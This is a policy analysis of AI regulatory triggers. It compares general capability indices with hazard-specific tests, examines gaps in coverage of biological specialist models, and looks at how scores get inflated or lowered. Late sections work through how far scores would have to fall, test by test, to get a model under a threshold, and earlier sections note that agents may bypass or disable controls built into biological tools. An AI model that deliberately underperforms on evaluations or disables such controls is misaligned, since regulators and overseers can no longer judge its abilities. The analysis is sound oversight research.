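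If enough developers published results from newer hazard tests, those results could settle whether general scores predict dangerous abilities. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for scores on four recent cyber benchmarks and found them for only two of the models it surveyed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A link is at least plausible. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that offensive cyber skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

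Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked instead whether common benchmarks contain questions about the risks the European Union regulates. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber abilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. More than half concerned the tendency to make things up, mainly because the researchers counted ordinary factual questions in that category.

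The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, although coding ability matters a lot for hacking. Their six benchmarks include none of the four in the Joint Research Centre's worked example. The AI model's sorting agreed substantially but not perfectly with human experts' sorting, and small errors matter when a category has only 17 questions. The researchers also acknowledge that companies run specialized tests outside these benchmarks.

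Ren and colleagues found that general benchmarks can predict hazardous knowledge even though they were not written to test it. So the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* don't prove that general scores fail to predict self-replication. To establish a link, someone has to give the same models both a general benchmark and a test of the specific hazard. Researchers have done this for weapons knowledge, but a legislator who relies on a general index to predict loss of control is still mostly guessing.

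### Uneven profiles and rough rankings

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival method, objects to extracting factors from whatever models and tests are available. In psychology, the human population changes slowly and researchers spent decades assembling varied tests, whereas AI models change every few months and the tests lean toward a few subjects. If nearly all current models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, their scores on it hardly vary and factor analysis can't detect it.

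This is a serious problem for a hazard trigger, because nearly all models lack a dangerous ability when it is new. Before April 2026, no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Every model would have scored zero for completing it, and no statistical method could have related those zeros to general ability.

A single number also hides uneven abilities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern across most generations of Claude, although the math gap had shrunk to within one point for two recent models. The ADeLe Team would rate every task on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and give each model a profile on the same scales. A regulator could then compare a model's profile with the demands of a dangerous task. On kinds of task the method had not seen, its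 predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for the 15 models tested, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the most advanced of those models was OpenAI's o1, and the team says the method needs updating for today's agents.

Defenders of an index can reply that a first screen needs only a rough ranking, not a detailed profile. The strength of this reply depends on how closely general and hazard scores are correlated. Suppose both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.86, and the regulator wants to find the fifth of models with the highest hazard scores. If it flags the top fifth by general score, it misses about 30 percent of those high-hazard models. If it flags the top two-fifths, it misses only about 6 percent, but a little over half of the flagged models get extra testing they don't need.

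With a correlation of 0.39, the same generous screen misses about 38 percent. The reply therefore works for a low threshold that separates advanced models from the rest of the market, but not for a high threshold meant to identify the dangerous models among the leaders. Frontier-relative thresholds tend to be the second kind.

### The 2026 jump in cyber ability

Claude Mythos Preview, a recent model, can be used to check the link between general scores and dangerous abilities. Anthropic tracked the model on an internal version of the Epoch index, and testers compared it on several cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The index values below are readings from a graph by *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis posted on LessWrong.

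| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | about 153 | about 161 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
| AISI's simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Firefox flaws that the model could turn into working attacks | 1, unreliably | 4 |

The general index rose by eight points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The cyber scores also rose, but by very different amounts. The CyberGym score rose by a quarter, while the share of network attacks completed rose from zero to three in ten.

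A moderate general gain can produce a leap like this when an attack requires a long series of steps. If a model has an 80 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, it completes the whole attack about once in 1,260 attempts. At 95 percent, it succeeds about once in five. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that counting completed steps gives earlier warning than a pass-or-fail result. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

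Mythos Preview was ahead of trend by a similar number of months on a general capability index and a cyber index. A comment on the LessWrong analysis quotes a later Anthropic system card, which puts the model 5.8 points above a general trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The two indices use different data, and Anthropic fitted its trend to only eight models. Even so, the general index seems to have captured most of the jump in cyber capability.

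The general score did not give advance warning. Someone extending Anthropic's trend in February 2026 would have expected a score like Mythos Preview's about five months later than it came. Forecasters who looked only at cyber ability did no better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

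Once testers had the finished Mythos Preview, either a general or a hazard-specific trigger could have caught it. It had the highest score on Anthropic's index, so any trigger that covered the most capable models would have covered it. But officials could not have known from the score to contact banks rather than virology laboratories. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, Bailey (2026) also attributes the American government's surprise partly to politics. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, which made it hard for the company to brief officials candidly about what was coming.

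Two models with similar general scores can also differ more in a particular skill. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports public index scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which is slightly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than the standard GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Yet on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. Epoch AI attributes this conflict to some testers' use of an early version of Mythos Preview and to several benchmarks being close to saturation.

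Cyber ability also consists of several skills. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a leap in exploiting software flaws but not in finding them, because earlier models were already good at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software tool, received reports of one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A hazard-specific trigger based on finding flaws might have covered earlier models and shown little change in April.

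### When newer models do worse

At least one of the newest models appears to be an exception to the premise that abilities rise together. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two leaders on the Epoch index, scored below it.

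With 92 pairs, a score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The original 60 percent was barely distinguishable from chance, so the new results may not show a decline. They do show that large gains on general benchmarks brought no visible gain in judging research proposals. An AI system that ran a research program without people would need to make such judgments, though making them is not a hazard in itself. When a danger depends on judgments that can't be checked quickly, a general index could easily overstate a model's ability.

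### From ability to harm

Hazard tests need supporting evidence just as general indices do. For a hacking test, that means evidence that higher scores go with more damage from hacking, or at least a greater chance of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, calls success on capture-the-flag tasks "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world offensive uplift. In biology, the laboratory trial with novices showed a similar gap between impressive test answers and practical success.

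Recent attacks also cast some doubt on whether a high general score is necessary for dangerous abilities. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

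Open models have scored well below closed ones on hazard tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American assessment from July in which Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning browser flaws into attacks. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 percent, while the best closed models score about 70 percent. The British agency didn't say which open models the attackers used, but a cyber threshold set near the level of the best closed models would probably have missed those models.

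Cost is part of the explanation. For example, a criminal with $10,000 might have a choice of two models. One succeeds in 30 percent of attempts at $500 each, so the money buys 20 attempts and about 6 successes. The other succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts but costs $10 each, so the money buys 1,000 attempts and about 50 successes. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice, and British officials observed in March that attacks by current models were fairly easy to detect. Still, a test that reports only the success rate would wrongly rank the first model as more dangerous.

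The attacker's software matters as well. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes an experiment in which a setup found all nine target flaws with expert assistance and none when it worked autonomously. The researchers had refined the assisted version against the same target through five revisions, so the perfect score overstates its ability. The result still suggests that a skilled team could do considerable damage with a model that looks harmless in an ordinary test.

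The evidence from software flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This looks like strong evidence that cyber test scores carry over to real software, but defenders, not attackers, found the flaws, and greater spending could account for some of the rise. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort.

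Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, so the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from under 700 to over 1,400. These counts don't measure how often attackers used each flaw or how much damage they did, and aren't enough to show whether AI has increased the danger.

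On this evidence, hazard tests are better than general indices at identifying what a model could help someone do, but neither is good at predicting how much harm will follow. The link between test scores and harm is even harder to check for biological weapons, because there are far fewer attacks to study.

### What each trigger predicts, and how far ahead

A general index mainly predicts results on other tests. Epoch AI publishes curves that give the expected score on each benchmark at any index value. A regulator could fit a similar curve to a hazard test and find, for instance, the index value at which models begin to succeed in one attempt in ten. The regulator would need hazard test results from enough models around that value, so the curve would be least reliable for an ability that had only just appeared. Anthropic had a related problem with Mythos Preview, because most of the benchmarks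 it used were too easy to give a precise measure of the model's ability.

A hazard test measures a particular ability under particular conditions at the time of the test. The result does not help predict what the next model can do unless the test has several levels of difficulty or gives partial credit, as AISI does by counting completed steps.

To look further ahead, a regulator has to extend a trend, whichever measure it uses. Suppose the length of cyber tasks that models can complete must double three more times before it reaches a dangerous level. That would take 24 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but about 14 at the rate it estimated in February 2026. Allowing for the three months between the estimates, the new results would have moved the expected date about seven months earlier. The next two models exceeded even the faster trend.

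Neither kind of trend predicts when harm will occur. AISI reported Mythos Preview's first complete attack on its simulated network in April 2026, and British officials said AI-assisted attacks began rising in September. If dangerous abilities appear in the strongest closed models shortly before cheap models make them common, testing the strongest models for hazards might give some months of notice. However, this is only one case, and the attackers were mostly not using the model that AISI had tested.

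## Coverage of narrow specialist systems

Hazard tests on the strongest general models do not detect dangers from other kinds of systems. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may be able to design new biological molecules but unable to read a sentence. It would score zero on all four tests in the Joint Research Centre's formula, leaving only the constant, −5.25, as its index value. The lowest value among the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues scored is −3.96, for Llama 2 13B. A program that picked multiple-choice answers at random would also get a higher value than the biological model, about −4.2, because it would be right on roughly a tenth of the MMLU-Pro questions and a quarter of those in GPQA-diamond.

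The sequence model would get −5.25 whether it designed laundry enzymes or toxins. Under the staged version of the proposal, it would be exempt after the first test. The Epoch index would give it no score, because the index needs results from at least four benchmarks. Adding a biological design test to the basket would hardly help, because a perfect score on one of five equally weighted tests and zeros on the others average 20 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that their method is only as general as its benchmarks, and that coding tests, for example, would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

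### The main kinds of specialist

Biological design tools work with sequences, structures and molecules instead of sentences. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Arc Institute trained on genomic data, can predict the effects of genetic changes and help with genome-scale design. ESM3 designs proteins, and other tools predict properties such as a virus's drug resistance.

Developers usually make a model for cyber work by training a general language model further on code and security problems. The model can take the ordinary tests, but its general score may barely reflect the new skill. Llama 3.1 405B has an index value of 0.52, well below the 0.99 of the reference model, GPT-4o. If cyber tuning raised its score on the HumanEval programming test from 83 to 100 percent and left its other scores unchanged, its index value would be 0.86, which is still below the threshold no matter how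 good the model had become at breaking into networks.

Developers can also distill or fine-tune a small model so that it keeps one ability of a larger model and little else. This is common in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 253 are fine-tuned versions of existing models. ESM-2, a family of protein models, is the most common starting point, with 58 descendants.

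Under European law, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so a small firm could tune a model for one dangerous task and stay well below the threshold.

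### What biological models can do and how many have safeguards

RAND, an American research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated the misuse potential of 57 leading biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they placed 13 in the red category, for tools of high concern, and 15 in amber, for tools that need individual follow-up. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

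Few developers of such tools do any safety work before release. In Epoch's database, 2.5 percent of models have a documented risk assessment and 2.3 percent have a documented test for dangerous abilities. Only 3.2 percent have safeguards of any kind, such as filtered training data or restricted access. That figure includes the leading general language models, 95 percent of which have safeguards. Among the other models, the share is 1.4 percent, or about 17 models.

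The figure is low partly because many of these models are harmless. A tool that predicts whether a drug molecule will dissolve doesn't need a safeguard against bioterrorism. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which describes an earlier dataset, found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The newer database would also miss any precautions that developers didn't write down, because an AI model extracted most of its entries from published papers. Still, 13 of the 57 leading tools were red, so it is hard to believe that only one or two in a hundred need protection.

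Nobody has measured the danger from biological AI tools very well. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) are skeptical of the evidence on both these tools and chatbots. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 forum post, points out that researchers have built several tests and run a laboratory trial for general-purpose models, but basic measurements of biological models are still missing. Because there is no accepted scale for specialist models, legislators can't simply adopt a threshold for them as they can with the general capability indices.

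### How laws have tried to reach specialists

Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that has since been revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The biological threshold did not require a model to have general capabilities, so it could cover specialist systems.

But most specialist models are small. Among the biological models for which Epoch could find training compute, the figures ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so a 10^23 FLOP threshold would cover only those near the top. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would need 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

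A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. Epoch considers the amount and quality of data a tighter constraint than compute on biological models, and perhaps even more so for abilities relevant to misuse. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for risk in this field. On this evidence, a small model trained on unusual pathogen data could be much more worrying than a large model trained on ordinary proteins, but the 2023 order would have covered only the large one.

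Annex XIII of the European AI Act, which Holistic AI reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Point (d) includes the type of inputs and outputs, with biological sequences as the example. But the annex applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

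The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test for generality. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The American order uses the same number to nearly the opposite effect, because the guidelines' output condition excludes most biological models regardless of training compute. The guidelines list chess and weather models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, as examples that fall outside the Act's definition.

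A lawyer could make two arguments that Evo 2 is covered. The first is that DNA sequences are strings of letters, and the guidelines count computer code as text. The second is that the guidelines allow for exceptional models that fail the working test but are still general, and a large biological model can support many different tasks. Neither argument looks strong. The Commission chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the drafters probably did not intend "generality" to mean a wide range of tasks within genetics.

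Point (d) then applies mainly to hybrids, such as a biological model that Google built on its language model Gemma. Such hybrids may become more common. The duty to assess biological risk doesn't cover pure sequence models, though. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that this duty falls on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

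The following table applies the main American and European rules to two invented specialists, each trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Model of biological sequences | Small language model tuned for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Probably not covered, because it isn't general-purpose | Only if it is still general-purpose and the Commission designates it |
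| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Not covered |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Not covered | Possibly under the text, but probably not under the terms described in briefings |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. They concede in an appendix that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. They suggest using several thresholds, each sufficient alone: one based on general capabilities and others on specific areas of risk. A hazard-specific trigger would cover narrow systems only if the law also dropped the requirement of generality. The European Code of Practice covers biological weapons, for example, but it doesn't apply to a sequence model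 that the Act already excludes.

### Specialists operated by general agents

Even if the requirement is dropped, it is still unclear which system to test. Biological tools often need a user who can work at a command line, prepare the data correctly and interpret technical output. A novice may be unable to use the tool without help, and a chatbot may be unable to do the design work without the tool. Both could pass separate tests, even if the chatbot could operate the tool for the novice.

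Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language-model agents on choosing and operating biological tools. Many scored at or near 80 percent on choosing a tool when the question named the function needed, but all did worse when they had to work out the function from a realistic scenario. The agents could often operate the two tools tested, ESM3 and a program that predicts how viruses evade immunity, but most were not fully consistent. Failures frequently came from mishandled data or other errors in working autonomously, and adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help.

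These were early steps in using a tool, far short of making a weapon, but they show that the expertise needed to use a tool is no longer fixed. A sequence model released in 2024 could meet a hazard-specific trigger in 2027 because someone else had released a better agent, and the sequence model's developer might not know.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends testing agents and tools in combination. Seven agents and the 57 tools in the RAND index make 399 pairs. Restricting the tests to the 13 red tools leaves 91 pairs, and each new agent adds 13. Testing that many seems feasible if the tests are automatic, but not if each one needs a laboratory.

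It makes sense to put this duty on the agent's developer, which usually has far more money than a university group and releases new versions more often. The AI Act provides some basis for this. Under point (e) of Annex XIII, the European Commission must consider the tools a model has access to, and it has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation. The annex doesn't specify whether "access" includes a tool that the user installs, the case that matters most here. A regulator could settle this by publishing a list of tools to test with, perhaps drawn from the continuously updated observatory that RAND is building.

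Controls inside the biological tool are a weak alternative. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable such controls. Agents might also rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, and a duty that applied only to the original tool might not cover the copy.

### Generalists with hazardous data removed

If a developer removes detailed material on dangerous pathogens from a general model's training data, the model's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly change. Under a general capability index, it therefore has the same duties as a rival model trained on that material. A hazard-specific trigger can distinguish between the two models, which gives developers a reason to filter their data.

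The advantage lasts only as long as the model lacks the ability. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 filtered sequences related to certain pathogens out of the training data, but Epoch AI warns that anyone with a model's weights can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the right data. An AI agent might also make up for a missing ability by looking up the relevant facts or using a specialist tool.

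The test therefore must match the form of release. If the developer publishes the weights, testers should try to restore the ability with a budget a plausible attacker could afford, then apply the trigger to the result. If users can reach the model only through the company's servers, testers can limit themselves to the tools and fine-tuning the company offers. They should also test any special access for trusted customers, since the second GovAI report finds that developers evaluate biological risk less consistently for that access than for ordinary use.

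### Useful research caught by a broad definition

Many abilities on a list of biological hazards are also reasons to build specialist biology models. For example, predicting which mutations will help a virus evade immunity can help vaccine designers prepare for them. A trigger that covered every model able to predict the properties of pathogens would also cover tools for tracking outbreaks and anticipating drug resistance.

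Definitions based on the type of training data are broader still. Of the 57 tools in the RAND index, 29 were neither red nor amber, even though these were leading tools, which one would expect to be more worrying than average. If each assessment took one expert a week, assessing all 1,196 models in Epoch's database would take about 23 years, compared with roughly half a year for the 28 red and amber tools. A definition based on what a model can do, like the one in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, comes closer to covering only the red and amber tools.

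Even with a narrow definition, regulators would need an inexpensive way to find the models that might meet it. Developers could answer a few questions about each model's function and training data, and only models with worrying answers would go on to testing. Some developers would answer carelessly or dishonestly. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant rapid exemptions, which would help developers whose harmless tools were flagged by mistake.

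### Whether the need for experts makes specialists safer

Critics of wide coverage can reply that specialist tools add little risk because only experts can use them, and experts who wanted to cause harm could already do a good deal without AI. This argument has some merit. In the trial with novices in a real laboratory, general models did not raise the share who completed the workflow, and a sequence model that can't produce explanations should help a novice even less. Someone who designs a molecule with a specialist tool also still has to do all the laboratory work.

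The results from Lee and colleagues weaken the reply but don't yet defeat it, because the agents made errors. A more basic objection is that experts can be dangerous too. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people should worry about AI helping even a state such as Russia build worse weapons than any seen so far. In that scenario, AI makes the worst possible outcome worse, and the number of people who can use the tool hardly matters. A trigger based only on help to novices would miss this danger.

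Regulating published tools might do little to stop a state, however. Epoch puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run in the high millions of dollars, which a government with a weapons program could pay. The duties would have more effect on small groups that have scientific skill but lack the data or money to build their own model. Nobody knows how many such groups exist, though the case for covering specialist systems depends heavily on their number.

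The burden on science is easier to see. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models and rarely have compliance departments. Open release is also common. About 58 percent of the models in Epoch's database have public code for running them, and fewer than 4 percent are available only through a controlled interface. Duties that delayed publication by months would interfere with how researchers check and build on each other's work, and for most models they would not improve safety.

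For the few high-concern tools, the duty has to apply before release, because a university can't recall weights that others have already downloaded. The duty could require managed access rather than a ban. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a framework for this, in which developers sort tools by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. A vaccine laboratory could then use a red tool that an anonymous visitor could not download. Other researchers would lose some ability to inspect and modify the tool, which is a real drawback, but a much smaller one if the restriction covers 13 tools instead of a thousand.

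One country can impose such a duty on only part of the field. Epoch knows which organizations were involved in 865 of the models, and 29 percent of those models came from cross-border collaborations. A research team that disliked one country's rule could therefore often release its model from another.

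## Manipulation of scores by developers and models

Even when a law covers a system, the developer can change the score that the law relies on. High benchmark scores help sell models, so developers have a reason to raise them. But when a law sets a threshold, a developer just above it can avoid an audit or a delayed release by scoring slightly lower. Manufacturers in other industries have manipulated tests for both commercial and legal reasons. Phone makers have set their devices to run faster when a benchmark app starts, and Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to emit less during laboratory tests.

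### Inflated scores

Developers can inflate scores by training on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, the raw models that developers later tune into products. It gave each model some solved examples and a question from a public benchmark, then let the model keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out more questions from the same benchmark, with the official answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the HumanEval programming problems this way, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74 percent. The other two models reproduced less than 10 percent.

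Leaked answers to HumanEval, one of the four tests in the Joint Research Centre's example, could be enough on their own to make a model meet the trigger. Amazon's Nova Pro has an index value of 0.74, below the 0.99 of the reference model, GPT-4o. If Nova Pro had scored 100 percent on HumanEval instead of 82, its index value would have been 1.10.

The researchers also recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it shows that ERNIE's lead could come entirely from leaked questions.

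The agent tests in the full European proposal have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce official bug fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI also reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59 percent of them. Many had automatic checks that reject correct solutions, so a model can pass by remembering the official fix but fail with a correct fix of its own. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were also broken.

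A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

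Most of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize. Their paper also reports inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 versions in another. But the test with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation, and it shows that luck alone can move a model several ranks.

Under a fixed threshold, the main effect of inflated scores is to cover models that are weaker than they look. A developer who objects would have to admit that its advertised scores were too high. When a reference model sets the threshold, inflating that model's scores can also exempt competitors. If each of GPT-4o's four scores had been five percentage points higher, the threshold would have risen from 0.99 to 1.50, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B would no longer have met it.

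### How far a score has to fall

Under the Joint Research Centre's formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index value of 1.78, which is 0.79 above GPT-4o's. The formula's four coefficients add up to 10.15, so losing one percentage point on every test lowers the index by about 0.10. The developer could therefore bring Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to GPT-4o's value by lowering all four scores by 7.7 points.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | After losing 7.7 points | Mistral Large | Points to lose if only this test changes |
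|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.5% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 30 |
| GPQA-diamond | 56.1% | 48.4% | 41.9% | 24 |
| MATH-level-5 | 56.6% | 48.9% | 55.6% | 34 |
| HumanEval | 93.9% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 40 |

Spoiling roughly one correct answer in ten would be enough to bring the model below the threshold. The resulting scores would look much like Mistral Large's, so nothing in them would alert a regulator. Concentrating the loss on one test would be more conspicuous. On GPQA-diamond, for example, the score would have to fall to 32 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The capability of a model well above the threshold is also harder to hide, since o3-mini would have to lose 21 points on every test.

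The staged version of the proposal is easier to game than the formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could escape at the first stage by scoring about 13 points lower on MMLU-Pro, but it would have to score 30 points lower to escape under the formula.

A developer whose model scores near the threshold may be able to get under it without changing the model, by choosing which run to report. With a typical random error of 0.13 in the index, the lowest of ten complete runs would be about 0.20 below the average. Reporting only that run would lower Qwen2.5 72B's score from 1.11 to below GPT-4o's. A rule that fixes the number of runs and requires developers to report all of them would prevent this.

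### Weak elicitation

The largest distortion in the Joint Research Centre's data was accidental. The token limit reduced DeepSeek-R1's index value to −2.66, while DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, scored 1.83. If R1 was at least as capable as V3, the limit lowered its score by about 4.5 points, nearly six times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet would need to lose. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, may have had the same problem, since it scored 80.5 percent on HumanEval but only 1.5 percent on GPQA-diamond.

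A regulator could have spotted the fault in R1's result from the score alone, because the model got 7 percent on GPQA-diamond, where guessing gives 25 percent. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how clinicians use the same principle. A patient who can't answer the questions on a multiple-choice test will score around chance, so a much lower score must have another cause. Checking for such scores takes almost no effort, but it would miss an eight-point drop in the score of a model that still performs well above chance.

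The measurement rules that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose might not have prevented the fault, because they don't fix how much text the model may write on the question-and-answer tests. A developer could follow them exactly and still set a limit low enough to ruin the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that the regulator supply complete software for running the tests, which would be safer, provided somebody checks that the software works with each kind of model.

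Poor elicitation also affects companies' own tests for dangerous abilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives two examples from tests of AI research skills. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test, but had scored 0.51 in METR's test on the same set of tasks. Stein-Perlman chose these as bad cases, and Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, the gaps are far larger than the eight points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the threshold.

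These results don't show that either company wanted a low score. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its evaluations did not let the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Outsiders usually can't judge how hard a company tried to get a high score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the least developed items in all the reports it compared.

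### Whether reputation keeps scores honest

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation discourages developers from lowering their scores, because customers would think the model was worse. This is a good argument when the scores come from general benchmarks. Losing 7.7 points on every test would have turned Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clear lead over GPT-4o into a tie, and Anthropic would probably have lost more in sales than it saved on legal work.

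The argument that reputation discourages developers from lowering their scores assumes that customers and the regulator see the same score. Singh and colleagues note that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena need not match the one available to the public. A developer could also advertise one version's results and give the regulator another's. To address this, the law could count the highest score the developer has published for any close variant of the model. Reputation would still have little effect on a developer that competes mainly on price or uses its model only internally.

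A high score on a bioweapons test does much less for a developer's reputation. Very few customers choose a model because it can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a low score loses the developer little business and may spare it expensive safeguards. Cyber tests fall in between, because a high score attracts customers who want to find flaws in their own systems.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This is evidence that developers don't always hide hazards. But the companies were following policies they had written themselves, and could keep selling the models once they had added safeguards. It would be unwise to expect the same candor if a high score meant a ban on release.

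### Telling removal from concealment

A low score on a hazard test can also mean that the developer has removed the ability, as the legislator wanted. A hidden ability can produce the same score, so the regulator cannot tell from the score alone whether the ability has been removed or hidden.

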